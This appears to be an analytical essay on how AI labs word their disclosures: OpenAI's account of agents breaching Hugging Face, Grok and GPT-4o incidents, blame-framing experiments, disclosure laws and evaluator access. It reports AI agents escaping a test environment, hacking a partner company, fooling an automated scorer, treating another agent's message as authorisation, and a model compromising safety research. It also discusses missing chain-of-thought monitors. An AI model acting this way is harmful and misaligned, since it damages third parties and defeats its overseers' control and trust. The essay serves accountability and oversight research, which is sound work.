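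In its July post, OpenAI mentioned only a general need for better monitoring during internal tests. In the August texts, it admitted that it already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It added that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Outsiders now know that OpenAI was using a suitable precaution elsewhere, and roughly how much an improved version would have helped.

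OpenAI also traced the models' behaviour back to its own training. In July it described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution", which attributes a property to the models without giving a cause. The August report explains that during training, some models earned rewards for getting answers in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, and that such rewards can make a model more likely to do the same again. The post says "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". The passive does little harm here, since readers know that OpenAI trains its models. A regulator would still want to know whether anyone could have noticed at the time, because OpenAI found the trend only when it reviewed the records after the incident.

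In the Astra card, published a week later, OpenAI used "we" as the subject when describing repairs and other subjects when describing faults. The August post follows the same pattern in places. "We" is the main subject of four of the eight sentences in its section on incident response, and all four are about improvements. The two sentences about what went wrong have other subjects, "weaknesses" in the first and "an internal team" and "some early signals" in the second. The post's bluntest sentence, "this incident should never have occurred", has the incident as its subject. The pattern has clear exceptions elsewhere in the post, where OpenAI wrote "we did not enable" and "we did not extend".

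### What stayed out of the account

The fullest published list of omissions is in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026). It lists three: the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, all code, and the striking messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August.

The messages missing from the report matter least, because the same-day blog post quotes many messages and excerpts from the agents' private reasoning. Some of these are unflattering. In one, an agent treats another agent's "GO" as authorisation. The report itself quotes only one real message, an agent's request for a file, so someone who read only the report would overestimate how secretive OpenAI was.

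OpenAI's report is harder to check because it includes no code. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI did give a timeline with entries timed to the minute, and Hugging Face can check the parts that concern it against its own records. But nobody outside OpenAI has records to check the report's account of what happened inside OpenAI.

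Leaving out the prompt is the most serious of the three omissions because the claim that "no human directed" the actions depends on what the prompt said. The agents disobeyed if their instructions forbade them to leave the test environment, but the people who wrote the instructions share more of the blame if they told the agents to find the answer and set no limits. The test, ExploitGym, comes with standard prompts that a company can use unchanged or rewrite, and OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the prompts.

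OpenAI also omits information about several decisions that Fortune's list doesn't include. It doesn't identify who approved running the test without monitors, whom the team that saw the signs in May told, or who let the test continue on June 27. Describing the restart in July, after the incident of July 5, OpenAI first writes "cybersecurity evaluations resumed", which makes the tests the subject and leaves out who restarted them. A few paragraphs later it writes "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations". This attributes the restart to the company, but readers don't learn who there gave permission, or whether whoever did had heard about the message board.

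OpenAI's plans suggest why this might be missing. It promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", and in the report it undertook to "clarify decision rights". OpenAI may not have had a settled answer in July about who could restart a test, though this is an inference and OpenAI doesn't state it. It did write that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the earlier events.

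Software engineers often write "blameless" post-mortems, which describe what systems and teams did without naming people, because staff who fear punishment hide their mistakes. This custom would explain why OpenAI named no engineer, but not why it left out roles. "The head of security approved the restart" exposes the office more than the person, and OpenAI was willing to mention "on-call response staff" on June 27.

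The independent report can't fill the gap. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment, but their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned repairs and the events during training. They studied what the agents did and why, so agents are the subject of most of their sentences. When they mention OpenAI's part, their wording can be as indirect as the company's own, as when they describe agents that "had unintentionally been given an impossible task".

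The investigators disclose that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and they state that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". An analyst who codes wording therefore can't treat the independent report's phrasing as wholly independent of OpenAI, even if its findings are.

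OpenAI called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues differed on this point, concluding that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's post also describes this reasoning, but further down. Looking up answers is a more familiar form of cheating than learning how to fool a scorer, and it was the explanation that had already spread in July.

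### The argument over "rogue" agents

Critics objected to OpenAI's framing within days. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, who summed up the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the July post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

The law professor Kate Klonick has made the most developed version of this criticism. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), published on July 29, argued that OpenAI had presented a failure of control as a story about capability. Klonick writes that "The apology doubles as an advertisement", because admitting that its system hacked another firm by accident also lets OpenAI show how powerful the system is. OpenAI also enrolled the victim in its programme for trusted security customers. Klonick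 doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the breach, but worries about how legislators will respond. The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick thinks the bill responds to an overly powerful machine, when the incident had exposed a company that disabled its own safeguards without outside oversight.

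A second round began on August 29, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two reports for a general audience in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026). He described "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" and compared one agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson replied that such language distracts from the people at OpenAI, and concluded, "The danger is real, but the failures were human." Robert Hart made a similar argument in The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*. He compared saying that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face after losing control of its tools with saying that AI civilizations attacked it, and argued that such choices can shift responsibility from a company to what it built.

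Others objected to Patel's essay on different grounds. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope", and the economist Christian Catalini, who said the essay hid the real cause, training. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped Patel with the research, answered that it was "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without humanising language. Olson reports that Patel defended the essay by saying the behaviour makes little sense without concepts such as intention and collaboration.

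Casey Newton had argued from the other direction in late July, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The article answers people who dismissed the breach as marketing, or as nothing to worry about because software has no intentions. Newton grants that attributing motives to models "risks absolving" the people who build them, but argues that labs can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that the breach showed both. A company whose servers are under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient. Newton discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, though the argument doesn't depend on which lab was involved.

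### What the texts support

The word "rogue" does not appear in either of OpenAI's posts or in its report. It came from headlines, politicians and commentators. Klingebiel's "it went rogue" is therefore an interpretation of the July post, though a reasonable one given the seven sentences about models. An analyst who wants to hold OpenAI to its framing has to quote its own words, such as "hyperfocused" or "going to extreme lengths".

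Klonick's reading fits the July post well in one respect. OpenAI wrote there that the "primary lesson" was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", which presents the models' progress as the problem and the company as one of those trying to keep up. It also used the post to invite other defenders to apply for its trusted access programme. But the reading is too generous in another respect, because the post contains no apology that could double as an advertisement. Neither "sorry" nor any form of "apologise" occurs in OpenAI's two posts or its report. Hugging Face did apologise publicly, to its own users, and OpenAI may have apologised to Hugging Face privately.

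Klonick ends by saying that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", but the August texts point more to a lack of monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. If that is right, the clearest failures were the missing monitors and the warnings that didn't reach the leaders in charge. Stronger containment would fix the problem Klonick describes, but fixing the one described in August would also require someone who monitors the environment and has the authority to act.

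Olson is right that OpenAI admitted to early signals, but they came about six weeks before the breach, not "months earlier". Olson's contrast between Patel's drama and OpenAI's "less cinematic" explanation is fair to the technical report. In its blog post, however, OpenAI wrote that an agent "forgot its initial qualms" and that agents "set their sights on" its internal networks, and it titled one section "An ecosystem of misalignment". Any objection to such language from a podcaster also applies to the company, whose wording has more bearing on accountability.

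Patel does hold OpenAI responsible. He calls AI training "kinda sloppy", points out that OpenAI accidentally gave its models impossible tasks, and writes that the company "seems to have gotten lazy" about its scorer. These criticisms are sharper than most in OpenAI's own report. His essay shows that a writer can humanise the agents and still blame the company. Experiments would be needed to find out whether readers remember the blame after so much humanising language.

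Seth's comparison with water running downhill leaves out the differences in how the agents behaved. OpenAI quotes some that read the message board and refused to join in, one of them because the activity was "clearly unethical". Whatever was happening inside them, a reader who wants to predict the next incident needs to know that some agents stopped and others went on. Catalini's point about training is stronger, since OpenAI's own findings on rewards support it.

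Newton's claim that both things are true has the most direct support in the August texts, which contain both the company's admissions and long passages in which models do things nobody had asked for. "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" leaves out that the agents organised themselves, which other labs running similar tests need to know, while "The agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves out everybody who could have prevented it. But Newton was criticising people who dismiss the incident, which neither Klonick nor Olson does. All three agree on most of the facts and differ over which ones a reader should hear first.

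Labs and journalists can avoid most of this quarrel by giving each actor its own verb, as in "OpenAI ran the test without its monitors, and its models broke into Hugging Face." Newton comes close, writing that OpenAI "lost control of its models" and that they then hacked a partner. In its July post, OpenAI described the break-in in detail and wrote that it ran the test without its usual filters, but it mentioned monitoring only as something to strengthen.

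### Grok's prompt and the flattering GPT-4o

Two shorter disclosures from 2025 show how differently labs can describe their own faults. On May 14, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. The company gave the time of the change, about 3:15 a.m. on the US west coast, but did not identify the person or team who made it.

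The passive here hides a more important actor than most of those in the Astra card do. "Unauthorized" places the fault with somebody who broke the rules rather than with the company, while "was made" doesn't identify that person. xAI then used another passive, saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The only clue is in the remedy. xAI promised to make sure that its employees couldn't change the prompt without review, which implies that an employee made the change and that a single employee had been able to. The company also referred to "a political topic" without naming it.

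It was the second such explanation in three months. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking. If one person could change the prompt without review in February, xAI knew about that weakness by May, but its May statement didn't mention the earlier case. Both changes were probably "unauthorized", but by May it was more useful to ask why the company had left such a change possible.

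The remedies in xAI's statement were better than its explanation. The company began publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders could see at least some later changes, and it promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot started to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two posts about it. In the first, on April 29, it wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". That sentence identifies OpenAI as at fault but doesn't explain how the update got through testing.

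The second post, on May 2, explains the decision to launch. OpenAI wrote that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no specific test for flattery. It chose to launch despite the testers' concerns, and wrote, "This was the wrong call". Readers can examine the decision because the post says what the company knew, what the alternative was and why it rejected it. But the post uses "we" throughout, so outsiders can't tell who overruled the testers.

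In its texts on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI never says it "decided" anything. In the August report, the models can "decide" to launch helpers, while OpenAI "determined", "identified" and "discovered". Some of this is excusable because the breach grew out of many small choices over two months, whereas launching the 2025 update was a single choice with a date. OpenAI had also not yet received a subpoena over flattery when it wrote about that update. Still, it took only a week in 2025 to publish its decision, the evidence for it and a verdict on it. Neither the August post nor the report on Hugging Face contains an equivalent sentence, such as one beginning "We decided to restart the tests on July 7 because".

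## Testing whether wording changes readers' judgements

A company that never begins a sentence with "We decided" withholds information from its readers. It may also escape some blame, depending on how people respond to the wording. Testing this requires experiments. Most existing experiments use descriptions of accidents, crashes or crimes, where researchers can change the verbs while keeping the events nearly the same.

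### A fire in a restaurant

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a short story in which a Mrs Smith accidentally starts a restaurant fire. Half read that "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". The others read that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". All rated her blame from 1 to 7 and said how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

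Students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.83 on average and charged her $935, compared with 4.01 and $689 among those who read the second. Both differences are about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary), which is large for a change to six verbs.

Fausey and Boroditsky compared verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, which they point out is different from comparing active with passive. The second version, "The candle toppled", is closer to OpenAI's statement that Astra's monitorability "has decreased" than to its agentless passive statement that safeguards "were intentionally not enabled". The second version also doesn't say whether Mrs Smith touched the candle, so some students may have pictured a different accident instead of judging the same one more kindly.

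In a second study, 179 students also learned how an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame. The wording still changed how much they charged her ($731 against $578), but the panel's rating had a larger effect. They charged her $426 on average when the rating was low and $974 when it was high.

The third study used a real event that nearly all of its 589 online participants had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume on live television. People who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, while people who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. Some participants also watched the video, and Fausey and Boroditsky found no sign that this weakened the effect of the wording. But each group had only about 100 people, so they could have missed a moderate weakening.

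Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies after registering their plans. With American adults, they replicated the original results, with effects of almost the same size. With Croatian students reading in Croatian, they found a much smaller effect on blame and none on financial liability.

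A master's thesis, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), then tested 13 new accident stories in Croatian on 462 young adults. The wording changed blame in four of the stories and punishment in none. If wording had no effect, chance would produce fewer than one such result in 13 on average, so there is probably some effect in Croatian, but it depends on the story. The language may explain the weaker results, or Croatians may not expect a restaurant guest to pay for an accident, even if they blame the guest.

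In English, much of the evidence for a large effect comes from a single story, about a napkin catching fire. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'He Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found that wording affected undergraduates' judgements, but they used the napkin story too.

### Crashes and police killings

News reports are more like incident disclosures than the restaurant story is. In 2019 Tara Goddard and colleagues tested three reports of a car hitting a pedestrian, on 999 people according to Gizmodo. The first was written like ordinary news, calling the crash an "accident" and mentioning the pedestrian's dark clothing. The second focused on the driver, and the third added facts about the road and other crashes. Readers of the first version put more of the blame on the pedestrian. Posavec objects that the team described its results without statistical tests and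 changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of grammar.

Von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people and did test the differences. The table gives the average share of responsibility readers assigned.

| Version | Driver | Pedestrian | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording ("Pedestrian hit by car") | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% |
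| Driver as actor ("Driver hits pedestrian") | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| Driver as actor, with context | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% |

Making the driver the actor shifted responsibility by four to five points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The second version also replaced "accident" with "collision", so this shift can't be attributed to grammar alone. The context added in the third version shifted the pedestrian's share by another 11 points. Readers learned that the road had no crossing, that drivers often sped there, and that five pedestrians had died in the city that year. The third version also removed the statement that the driver had "overlooked" the man. About 45% of readers of each version thought a fine was appropriate.

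This suggests checking a lab's account of an incident for missing facts before checking whether it leaves out who acted. OpenAI supplied a fact comparable to the missing crossing when it disclosed that it had monitors but hadn't run them on the tests in question.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 Americans one of four versions of a news story about a police killing and later asked them to retell it. Two assistants coded half of the retellings without knowing which version each person had read.

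| Start of the story | Retold it as police killing or shooting the man | Retold it in the active voice |
|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% |

The plain passive, with the officer after "by", did not significantly change how readers judged him. The last two versions, taken together, lowered the share who held him morally responsible by nine percentage points. Telling readers that the dead man was reportedly armed had an effect of the same size. Mentioning the weapon also reduced support for punishing the officer by about a fifth, compared with 7 or 8% for leaving the officer out of the sentence.

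These results support coding a passive that has a "by" phrase according to the agent named in that phrase. They are less clear about the agentless passive, because Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested it only in headlines that also contained the noun phrase "officer-involved shooting". Without that noun phrase, readers couldn't have known that police were present.

### AI as an agent or as a tool

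In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor tested whether describing an AI system as the actor takes blame off its maker. They had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company was more prominent as the chatbot's creator.

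The average ratings barely differed between the two wordings. On a scale from 1 to 100, students gave the AI 50 for responsibility when it was described as the agent and 49 when it was described as a tool. They gave the company 72 when the AI was the agent and 69 when it was a tool, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one Petersen and Almor had predicted.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that describing AI as an agent leads everyone to hold the company less responsible. They base this on a statistical model that also includes each student's experience with AI, so the reported effect of the wording may apply only at one level of experience and can't replace the averages. The two figures they report for the company also have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows, yet they say the effect grows. Their other finding,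 that students with little experience of AI gave the chatbot more responsibility when it was described as the agent, is more coherent, although the statistical evidence for it is modest.

The study was also small, with 122 people. It could reliably detect a shift of about 12 points, or half a standard deviation, in the company's rating. It would probably have missed a shift as small as the one the German team found, so it leaves the question open.

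An older experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, had a clearer result. Participants gave an AI system more responsibility for a work of art when the text presented it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. But people may not assign blame for a death in the same way they assign credit for art.

Two studies from 2026 varied the facts given to readers rather than the wording. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. British and American participants blamed the AI more than the user (78 versus 45 out of 100). A second group, told that the user had ordered the hacking, blamed the user far more than the AI.

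Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had skipped the security tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their view of the AI. Commentators who say that "rogue AI" wording protects companies assume that blaming a model reduces the blame placed on the company. These participants held both the developer and the AI responsible, though rating each on a separate scale made it easy to blame both.

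Carro and Lagnado came close to changing only the wording in one version of their scenario, which described the same AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user, who had asked only for money, was 28 in this version and 50 in the original. A technical account that lists many components might therefore reduce how much readers blame people, even if it leaves nobody out. The two figures come from separately recruited groups, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

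Courts divide fault into shares that must add up to 100%, rather than rating each party on a separate scale, and an AI system can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some fault on the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the system couldn't legally bear any fault and asked them to divide it again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

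In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording, but if a text does lead jurors to blame the model, that blame may not end up with the company.

The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, not regulators, safety researchers or specialist journalists. None of the experiments used a system card or a lab's incident disclosure.

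### Regulators and specialist journalists

A regulator would probably be harder to sway than the participants in these studies. Participants read only a paragraph or two, whereas a regulator can reread a report, compare it with an earlier version and ask for records. The panel's rating in the restaurant study and the road conditions in the German one both affected judgements more than the verbs did, which suggests that a reader with logs and testimony would rely less on grammar. Readers of a system card also know which company wrote it, so "the safeguards were not enabled" leaves much less doubt about which company was responsible than "the candle toppled" leaves about whether Mrs Smith was.

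Knowing the facts may not fully protect readers from the effect of wording, though. Watching the Super Bowl video didn't remove the effect of the verbs. People who read that a man "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" were almost as likely as other readers to report that police had killed him, so most had understood what happened. The researchers think the wording changed how these readers responded to the facts, not which facts they took in. Petersen and Almor's result on experience is no reassurance about experts either, because half of their students rated their own experience with AI at 10 or less out of 100.

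Readers are sometimes right to let wording influence their judgement. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it, and those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to choose verbs that made the person involved the actor. A neutral witness's verbs are therefore some evidence of what the witness saw. A company describing its own failure isn't neutral, so a regulator should give its verbs less weight.

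The same link makes evidence from real texts hard to interpret. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee studied more than 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Posters' use of the passive voice to describe themselves varied with the verdict. The passive may have swayed readers, or people who had behaved differently may also have written differently.

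Specialist journalists can also pass on wording that doesn't influence them. In the police experiment, people reused the sentence structure they had read a few minutes earlier. Moreno-Medina and colleagues also compared statements from six police departments with television coverage of the same shootings, and found that vaguer statements tended to accompany vaguer coverage. They found no similar link between the vagueness of coverage and a station's owners or politics. In July, Axios similarly kept OpenAI's passive wording about the safeguards. Readers of such articles resemble the participants in these experiments much more than the journalists do.

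### The missing experiment

To test the effect on policy staff directly, a researcher could write two versions of one incident report. The report might describe a lab whose models escape from a test and break into another company, with the lab invented so that nobody has read about the case before. In one version the lab writes "we did not run our monitors" and "we saw the alert and let the test continue". In the other it writes "monitors were not run" and "the alert was seen, and the test continued". Both versions would state at the start that the lab ran the test, and every other fact would be the same.

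The participants would be people who work on AI for regulators, ministries and legislators. Each would read one version, chosen at random, without knowing that another existed. They would then do five things:

1. Rate how much the lab is to blame, from 0 to 100, and rate the models on a separate scale.
2. Say who had a duty to prevent the break-in.
3. Recommend a response, from no action through written questions to a formal investigation.
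4. Write the three questions they would most like the lab to answer.
5. Summarise the incident for a colleague in two sentences.

The researcher should register the rating of the lab in advance as the main result, because with five measures, one may well differ by chance. Coders who don't know which version a person read could check whether that person's questions are about who made the decisions and whether their summary names the lab as the actor. Afterwards, all participants would read the same short report by independent investigators and rate the lab again, to test whether a second source removes any effect of the wording.

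Recruitment would be the main difficulty. The researcher would need about 800 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the German one. With 300, they could detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Giving each person several incidents in mixed wordings would yield more data, but participants might notice the pattern. However, only two of the people who completed Posavec's 13 stories guessed the study's purpose.

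Passive wording could also make readers blame the lab more, since an experienced regulator who reads "the alert was seen" may suspect evasion. If some participants grew suspicious and others more lenient, the two reactions could cancel out in the averages, so the researcher should also compare the spread of the ratings. The summaries matter even if the ratings don't differ. An official might blame the lab just as much after reading the passive version, but copy "the alert was seen" into a briefing. A minister who read only that briefing wouldn't learn which company saw the alert.

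## Checking the words against evidence and asking for missing information

The minister could still learn which company saw the alert if an adviser noticed the gap and asked. Gaps are easy to miss in a well-written sentence but easier to see once a reader has copied the document's facts into a table with fixed headings.

### Six questions about each claim

Each row of the table covers one claim or failure that could change somebody's decision, such as a "low" risk rating or a safeguard that didn't work. Even a 300-page card may need only ten rows. For each one, the reader asks:

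1. Who acted? This can be a person, a team, the company or a model.
2. Who decided? The best answer is a role with the power to choose otherwise, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer.
3. Who knew about the matter, and when?
4. What evidence is public?
5. Who can check it, and do they need the lab's permission?
6. Who answers if the claim is wrong, and with what consequences?

A cell can stay empty because the lab left the fact out, is keeping it secret, or doesn't know it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, says that developers' documents differ so much that readers struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". A reader can mark an empty cell "open" at first, then change it to "not stated", "withheld" or "unknown to the lab" after searching the whole document and asking the lab.

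The two rows below concern Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They draw on Simula's analysis, Willison's copy of the passage that Anthropic later replaced, and the card's account of how Anthropic makes decisions. "Open" marks what these sources don't settle.

| Claim or failure | Who acted | Who decided | Who knew, and when | Public evidence | Who can check | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
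| Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks | The model, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | The Responsible Scaling Officer judged the model's overall bearing on the Risk Report; open for this finding | Anthropic, by June 9, 2026; exact date open | The result, in the card | The institute; others need access to Mythos 5 | Open |
| Fable 5 would give weaker help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user | Anthropic ("we've implemented new interventions") | "We", in the apology; role open | Anthropic, before release; the public, from June 9 | The original passage, the apology, and an estimate of 0.03% of traffic | Outsiders can no longer test it, because Anthropic replaced it | Anthropic apologised; other consequences open |

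A reader of the first row could ask when Anthropic received the institute's result, and whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had it before making the "ultimate determination". A regulator would also ask whether anyone proposed delaying the release. The reader could also ask for the two rates behind "seven times", because Simula's summary gives only the ratio. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% calls for a different response from a rise from 10% to 70%.

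The main question about the second row is who approved hiding the safeguard from users. A reader could also ask whether anyone at Anthropic objected before the release, how the company arrived at 0.03%, and whose approval another invisible safeguard would need. Answering these questions requires a role, a date or a number, whereas "Are you confident that the model is safe?" would probably get another answer that begins with "we believe".

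### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

If the column on who can check a claim contains "nobody", it should also give the reason, because the obstacles differ. Simula lists internal tools, unavailable settings and large computing budgets as reasons why outsiders can't reproduce some of Anthropic's best results.

A government institute might have the budget to repeat a test that a university can't afford, and Anthropic could publish its testing software. But outsiders can test a configuration that isn't for sale only if the company invites them. At the time of Simula's article, nobody outside Anthropic could run even the simplest check, because a US export control order had led the company to shut down both models for all users.

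Simula also accused Anthropic of reporting too quietly on setbacks in blocking prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) and in handling self-harm. This is a judgement about emphasis, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the results that made it possible.

Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test answers during training, than OpenAI and Google did in the cards Simula reviewed. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details. A reader would need to compare Anthropic's disclosures with both its competitors' and its own earlier ones to see both findings.

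### What the law makes labs disclose

Lawmakers now require labs to provide some of this information, though not always publicly. The table compares three sets of rules as of early December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
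| Who is responsible | "A person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model"; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | "Large frontier developers", with the same revenue test | The "provider", who develops a model and "places it on the market" |
| Models used only inside the lab | The framework must cover them; risk summaries go to the state | The framework must cover them | Covered during development if the lab later sells the model; otherwise disputed |
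| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalty for misleading statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |

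All three place the duties on the company, so a lab can't avoid them by making a model the subject of its sentences. But SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a very capable model trained with fewer falls outside the definition.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The company therefore writes the standard it must follow, which is how the wording of OpenAI's framework became a legal question in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The topics include internal governance, but a company can comply without publishing which person or office approved a release, which would leave the "who decided" cell empty.

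A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to somebody else, so a model that stays inside the lab needs no public report. But large developers must summarize their assessments of the risk from internal use for California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn about a dangerous internal model that journalists and other labs don't know about.

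California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower than the term suggests. It includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so an incident like it would probably have to qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. People could reasonably disagree about whether July's events met those conditions.

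SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A false statement in a system card is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A false claim about how a chatbot handles self-harm would usually fall under consumer protection law instead, which eight states have used to sue OpenAI.

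The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements in another way. Before selling a model, signatories give the EU's AI Office a model report covering the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The public gets less, since the code asks companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

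Signatories also have to assign responsibility for risk inside the company. METR's example framework, which draws on both the code and SB 53, divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. METR says it doesn't believe the framework reduces risk to acceptable levels. Still, a company that filled it in would have an answer for each "who decided" cell, at least in the version for officials.

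The European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run". A model that a lab eventually sells therefore has to meet the EU's risk requirements while it is still in development. It is less clear whether the requirements apply to an internal research prototype that the lab never intends to sell, like the one in the Hugging Face breach.

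### What evaluators may publish

Because officials keep much of this evidence confidential, the public depends partly on outside evaluators. Their contracts determine which cells they can fill.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post before publication. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

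Evaluators got better terms that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and confirmed that METR would publish its results. Anthropic has no veto over publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that the evaluators may disclose whether Anthropic required redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

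OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

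| Evaluator | Access | What the lab can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like" | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
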